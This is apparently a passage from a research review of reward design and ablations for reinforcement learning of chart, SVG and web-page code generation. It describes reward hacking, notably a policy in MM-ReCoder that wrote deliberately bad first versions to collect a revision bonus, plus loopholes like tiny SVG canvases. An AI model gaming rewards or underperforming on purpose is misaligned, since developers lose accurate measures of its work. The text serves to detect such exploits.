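In a blind human comparison, raters should see the target and two pictures in random order, one from a run with the safeguard and one from a run without it, and be allowed to call a tie. The pictures should not come from the trained and untrained models. Render failures should be counted separately, because otherwise raters will keep preferring a picture to an error message and the result will mostly reflect the render rate.

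**Deliberately built exploits.** Before any training, the developer can write a few dozen outputs that exploit known loopholes, pair each with an honest attempt at the same input, and score both under every version of the reward. For an exploit $e$ and an honest output $h$, a render bonus of $b$ gives

$$r(e)-r(h)=f(e)-f(h)+b\,(v_e-v_h)$$

where $f$ is the fidelity score, which is 0 for a crash, and $v$ is 1 if the output renders and 0 if it doesn't. When both outputs render, the last term is zero, so the bonus can't change which one scores higher. This settles the matter for a chart with wrong digits or an SVG with a canvas one unit wide without any training run. If the exploit is a program that crashes, the bonus does lower its rank.

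Constructed examples test the reward, but they don't show whether a policy would find the exploit during training. To test that, the developer can deliberately leave a known loophole open and train with and without the safeguard. In SVG training, for example, the pipeline could go back to taking the rendering size from the policy's code, and a script could count the programs that set a tiny canvas. Three runs of each version would be convincing if 30% of outputs used the exploit in every run without the safeguard and 2% did in every run with it.

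Researchers should also test a safeguard with more than one fidelity score, since it may fix a problem specific to one score. Hong and colleagues did this for image generation when they added ArtifactReward to five training rewards.

### What the published ablations isolate

Three projects varied a format or render term separately enough to compare results with and without it. Two others never removed theirs.

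| Project | Term | Programs that ran, without → with | Benchmark score, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Render bonus, plus rescaling | Not given | 79.0 → 79.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Zero reward for invalid pages | Not given | 24.9 → 25.8 |
| *ChartEditor*, Chen and colleagues | Format reward | 75.3% → 76.8% | 57.2 → 58.1 |
| *ChartEditor*, Chen and colleagues | Execution reward, added to format only | 66.3% → 73.8% | 50.8 → 54.6 as published |
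| *MM-ReCoder* | Format reward | Weight always 0.1 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Execution reward | Weight 0.5 in both stages | – |

Of the safeguards, the zero-reward rule of Li and colleagues has the strongest case for preventing an exploit. Their judge receives the page's source code along with the screenshots, so without the rule it might give a good score to plausible code that never produced a page. But the gain in the ablation could come entirely from more pages rendering. An increase in the share of pages that render from 77% to 80% would be enough to explain it.

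Scoring a set of broken pages with and without screenshots would show how often the judge mistakenly gives them high scores. The developer could then check how many of the highest-scoring outputs from a training run without the rule are broken in this way.

Li and colleagues took one useful measurement that doesn't depend on a visual judge, the pass rate on HTML unit tests, which check whether the page works. After training on the visual reward, apparently without the zero-reward rule, the Qwen model's pass rate fell from 65.0% to 63.3%, although its visual score rose. The full system passed 67.5%. The drop could mean that the visual reward alone taught the model to favour appearance over function, but it may be noise, since a Llama model's pass rate rose from 57.5% to 61.8% under the same training. A result for the visual reward plus the zero-reward rule would have shown whether the rule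 made a difference.

In *ChartEditor*, the format reward raised the average score by 0.9 points, entirely because more of the generated programs ran. The test set has 7,964 examples, so the choice of examples probably matters less than the variation between training runs. The evaluation also resembles the reward, because both match objects in the generated chart with those in the reference.

That ablation does not test the full method without its execution check. The full method's reward is the format reward plus the fidelity score, which is zero when the program fails. Only the version without the fidelity score has a separate execution reward. The 7.5-point rise in programs that ran is therefore the effect of adding an execution reward when the policy is otherwise rewarded only for format. It is little evidence of what adding one to a working visual reward would do.

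### An ablation that caught an exploit

The most revealing published ablation is in *MM-ReCoder*, which varied the weight of the bonus for improving on a first version. The policy had learned to exploit this bonus by writing bad first versions. The last column includes only charts for which both versions ran.

| Weight of the bonus | First versions that ran | Score of first version | Score of final version | Improvement on charts that ran |
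|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 10.1 |
| 0.3 | 79.0% | 73.7 | 83.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 71.8% | 72.5 | 77.7 | 3.1 |

With a bonus weight of 0.1, the final score was slightly higher than without the bonus, and the policy seemed to have become excellent at revising. The exploit was visible only in the scores of the first versions.

Testing several weights also helped. At a weight of 0.5, the final score was 6.2 points lower than without the bonus, so the damage was visible from the final score alone. A developer who has time for only one extra run per reward term may learn more by setting the term's weight well above the planned value than by repeating the run at the planned value.

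### Separate judges and human raters

Li and colleagues separated training from evaluation more carefully than most studies do, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B for the training reward and Gemini-2.5-Pro to score the finished models. They averaged results over three random seeds with the same sampling settings, but the three runs appear to be repeated samples from one trained model.

Using a different evaluator reduces the risk that the policy has only learned Qwen's preferences. But the evaluation rubric covers the same qualities as the training rubric, so the two judges may miss some of the same flaws. Li and colleagues also rely on an earlier study in which both models agreed with human experts over 90% of the time. That study came before this training, so it can't show whether the agreement holds once a policy has been optimised against one of the judges.

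In a double-blind comparison on 100 tasks, five human annotators ran code from the trained system and the untrained model, and a majority vote decided each task. The trained system was better on 50 tasks, equal on 30 and worse on 20. Excluding ties, it won 71% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 81%.

This result is good evidence that the whole system works. It doesn't show how much the zero-reward rule contributed, because the untrained model also lacked the visual reward, the acceptance rule for revisions and every other part of the system. Many of the wins may have been cases where only the trained system's page loaded. If the untrained model's pages rendered about 40% of the time and the trained system's about 80%, as at the start and end of training, only the trained system would have produced a page on at least 40 of the tasks.

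To check their judge, Ma and colleagues rated 200 charts from their supervised model by hand and compared the ratings with those of five automatic scorers. GPT-4.1's scores matched the human ratings best, followed by those of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which they chose as the training judge partly because it cost less. They conclude that this choice prevents reward hacking, but the charts came from the model before reinforcement learning, so it had not yet had a chance to exploit any judge. Repeating the comparison on 200 charts from the trained policy would test the claim.

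The comparison in *MM-ReCoder* shows why human ratings are worth the effort. Three annotators compared charts from its trained 7-billion-parameter model with charts from other models, using 100 examples for each pair of models. They saw the charts in random order and weren't told which model had made each one.

| Compared with | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartCoder | 37% | 43% | 20% |
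| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 19% | 33% | 48% |

After one revision, the small model beats Qwen3-VL-235B by 84.8 to 81.3 on the rule-based score, which was part of the training reward. But people preferred the larger model's charts more than twice as often as the small model's, and GPT-4o also rated the larger model higher, by 87.2 to 84.7. Judged by human preference, the rule-based score ranks the two models in the wrong order, so an ablation that used only this score could lead researchers to choose the wrong reward.

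The researchers also looked at every chart whose score rose after a revision. In 76.5% of them, a person could easily see the improvement.
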